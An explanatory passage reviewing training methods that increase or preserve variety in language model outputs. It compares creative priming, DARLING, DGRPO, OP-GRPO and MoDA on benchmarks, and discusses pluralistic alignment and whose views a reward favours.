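| DGRPO | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| DARLING | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| Creative priming | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| DGRPO, with a reward for deviation | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING, with a reward for deviation | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming, with a reward for deviation | 45.3 | 22.8 |

DGRPO and creative priming produced almost the same number of distinct answers, but far more of the answers from creative priming passed both thresholds. Most of the extra distinct answers from DGRPO were therefore either too close to what the model already said or not good enough.

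The second column is a harsh test of the original DARLING and DGRPO because neither method rewards deviation. When Albalak and colleagues added a reward for deviation, DARLING's count rose from 1.8 to 16.4, level with creative priming trained without that reward. DARLING's low original count was therefore mainly due to the missing reward. The addition also lowered DARLING's quality score from 93.6 to 88.4 and DGRPO's from 87.5 to 77.3.

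More samples per prompt did not stop DGRPO from narrowing its output. Albalak and colleagues used groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 to train the version that rewards deviation. From the smallest group to the largest, deviation rose from 25.6 to 33.5, but the number of distinct answers fell from 33.4 to 24.5, and quality fell to 69.1. GRPO's group average can't explain this, since it weakens a distance bonus slightly less in larger groups. A likelier reason is that deviation compares each response with a fixed set, so many copies of one strange answer can all score well. Optimising deviation more effectively could then narrow the output again.

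These tests are more independent of the rewards than most, because Albalak and colleagues deliberately used a different embedding model and a different quality judge for evaluation. However, their quality score includes surprise as a criterion, so it partly measures novelty.

Changes in style can still affect both kinds of score. In the same study, DGRPO's responses became terse, while DARLING's became long and heavily formatted. Creative priming changed the frequencies of common function words least, which supports the claim that its variety comes more from content. Creative priming also requires an extra step to generate a separate hint for each of the 64 responses.

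### A small model against GPT-5.4

Fu and colleagues tested whether OP-GRPO could make small models cover more viewpoints than much larger ones. The table gives NLI scores on the OP-V2 test set and coverage scores on OvertonBench. "Prompted" models were explicitly asked for several perspectives, while the OP-GRPO models were not.

| Model | OP-V2 | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, prompted | 21.2 | 0.394 |
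| Llama3.2-3B, OP-GRPO | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Modular Pluralism combines answers from several models, each trained on text from a different community. On OP-V2, the trained Qwen3-8B beat both Modular Pluralism and GPT-5.4 by eight points. On OvertonBench, GPT-5.4 led Qwen3-8B by only 0.013 over 60 questions, so the two models probably did about equally well.

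OP-V2 favours the trained model because its references come from the same dataset as the training references. The model has learned which kinds of viewpoint appear in that dataset and how they are worded. GPT-5.4 may give a sensible viewpoint that the list lacks, or word a listed one in a way that the NLI model doesn't match to the reference.

The prompted models' scores suggest that the two tests measure different things. Llama3.2-3B scored lower than Qwen3-8B on OP-V2 but higher on OvertonBench. Training with OP-GRPO then raised Llama's OP-V2 score by 24 points and its OvertonBench score by only 0.03.

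Even so, OP-GRPO improved scores on both tests for all four models that Fu and colleagues trained. GPT-5.4 gave several perspectives when asked, and the trained Qwen3-8B does so without being asked. That matters if most users who raise a contested question don't think to ask for other views. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 21.0 on OP-V2 when the prompt didn't ask for several perspectives.

### Does moral reasoning need a diversity reward?

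Training methods that preserve variety seem well suited to moral questions, because people with different values can defend different answers. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* tested this assumption with MoReBench, a benchmark that scores moral reasoning against rubrics. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to apply the rubrics, then used its scores as rewards.

The study compared two kinds of training. Reward-maximising methods push the model towards the highest-scoring responses. Distribution-matching methods are designed to make the probability of each response follow its reward, so that several good responses remain likely. The researchers expected distribution matching to do better on moral questions, but they found no significant advantage.

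*Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, apparently a later version of the study, reports that reward-maximising methods matched or beat the distribution-matching baseline across two model families and two moral-reasoning tasks.

The proposed explanation is that high-scoring moral answers are similar to one another. When Zhang and colleagues mapped responses by meaning, high-scoring moral responses lay closer together than high-scoring responses in mathematics, where quite different solutions can earn the same reward. If nearly all the best responses are in one region, a method that focuses on that region loses little by ignoring the others. This fits DARLING's results in mathematics, where variety helped most when the model had many attempts.

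A rubric can make responses similar even when people disagree about the question. Suppose a rubric for the question of lying to spare a friend's feelings gives one point each for discussing honesty, kindness, trust and the friend's wishes. A response that argues only from honesty and trust gets two points, and one that argues only from kindness gets one. A balanced response that discusses all four gets four points. The highest-scoring responses will resemble one another because each covers the same four considerations.

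In that case, the rubric rewards variety within a response and leaves little room for variety across samples. This would be a success under Overton pluralism, as long as the rubric's list is broad enough. It would fall short under distributional pluralism, because every sample would be the same balanced essay regardless of what share of people held each view.

A rubric that scores the soundness of reasoning but not the number of viewpoints would not measure breadth. A distribution-matching method might produce a wider range of defensible answers without earning a higher score for it. To test whether variety is needed, researchers would have to score breadth separately, for instance by asking people with different values whether any of the responses represents their views.

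The earlier version concludes that alignment tasks do not inherently require algorithms that preserve diversity. The later version, *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, is more careful. It limits its finding to current rubric-based rewards and says that the results do not make diversity unimportant. It also recommends checking how a particular evaluator distributes its rewards before choosing a training method. This is sensible, because whether a question looks contested is a poor guide to which answers a given reward will favour.

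### When should answers differ?

The value of variety depends on how the answers are used. For a factual question such as when Einstein was born, a second date would be an error. Varied attempts at a maths problem help if a checker can pick out a correct one, but without a checker, first-attempt accuracy matters more than variety.

One of Albalak and colleagues' examples is a request for a strong four-character password. The user sees only one answer, but variety across samples still matters because a password that the model gives to thousands of people is easy to guess. Names for new companies and ideas for school essays also lose value when other people receive the same ones.

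A doctor using a model for diagnosis might want several possible causes in one response, with reasons for each. If the model gave one confident diagnosis per sample and changed it each time, the diagnosis the doctor saw would depend on chance. *Forty Shades of Blue* names medical diagnosis as a field where varied answers could help, but warns that they could also be misleading or unsafe.

### Switching variety on and off

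Since the same model has to answer all these prompts, a permanent increase in variety is a blunt solution. MoDA uses mode conditioning, which ties variety to the role numbers in its instructions. After training, a developer has two options:

- In diverse mode, the model answers once under each role number. The application can show all the answers, rank them or have another model combine them.
- In standard mode, the developer leaves out the role number and the model gives a single response.

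The role numbers start with no meaning, so the model has to learn how the roles should differ. Some roles developed recognisable habits. *Forty Shades of Blue* also tested six written personas, a different opening word for each role, and a single role for all responses. Each of these gave slightly more variety than the untrained model, but less than numbered roles.

Without the role number, the trained model's behaviour is close to the original, with some losses. The paper's claim that omitting the number recovers the model's standard behaviour is too strong, because both modes share the same weights and training changed them, as the drop on GSM8K shows.

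Creative priming separates the two modes completely, because the response model never changes and leaving out the hint gives exactly the original behaviour. The hints also work with models that were not part of the training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they raised the number of distinct answers out of 64 from 2.8 to 28.5, and the quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3. A developer who can't retrain a commercial model could still use this method, but would have to generate a hint for each response.

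Neither method specifies who or what chooses the mode. Users who know that the answers are narrow can ask for more variety, but many won't know. An automatic system would need to distinguish factual questions from open ones, and some prompts are both. For example, "What caused the First World War?" involves well-established facts and a long-running dispute about their importance.

### Whose views count?

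For contested questions, each reward influences which views a model includes, even if a switch controls whether it gives one answer or many. GAPO gives every item on the list the same target share, which is reasonable for cities but would give a fringe opinion the same share as a common one. OP-GRPO also values each reference viewpoint equally, so the people or models that write the list determine what counts as complete.

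Fu and colleagues define the acceptable range of views as a set W(t) that changes over time. But the reference list in OP-V2 is fixed, so a model trained on it will keep presenting the views that seemed acceptable when the list was written. The definition also doesn't specify a society, although a view on blasphemy or gun ownership can be ordinary in one country and unacceptable in another.

Reviewers from varied backgrounds can reduce these problems but can't remove them. Their approval shows that the listed views are recognisable, but not that each group would have chosen those views to represent it.

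Under Fu and colleagues' definition of Overton pluralism, viewpoints should come with their trade-offs, uncertainties and the situations in which they apply, and should reflect different social groups. The three components of OP-GRPO's reward don't check for this, so a response can earn the maximum of 2.0 without telling the reader who holds a view, how common it is or what someone who disagrees would say.
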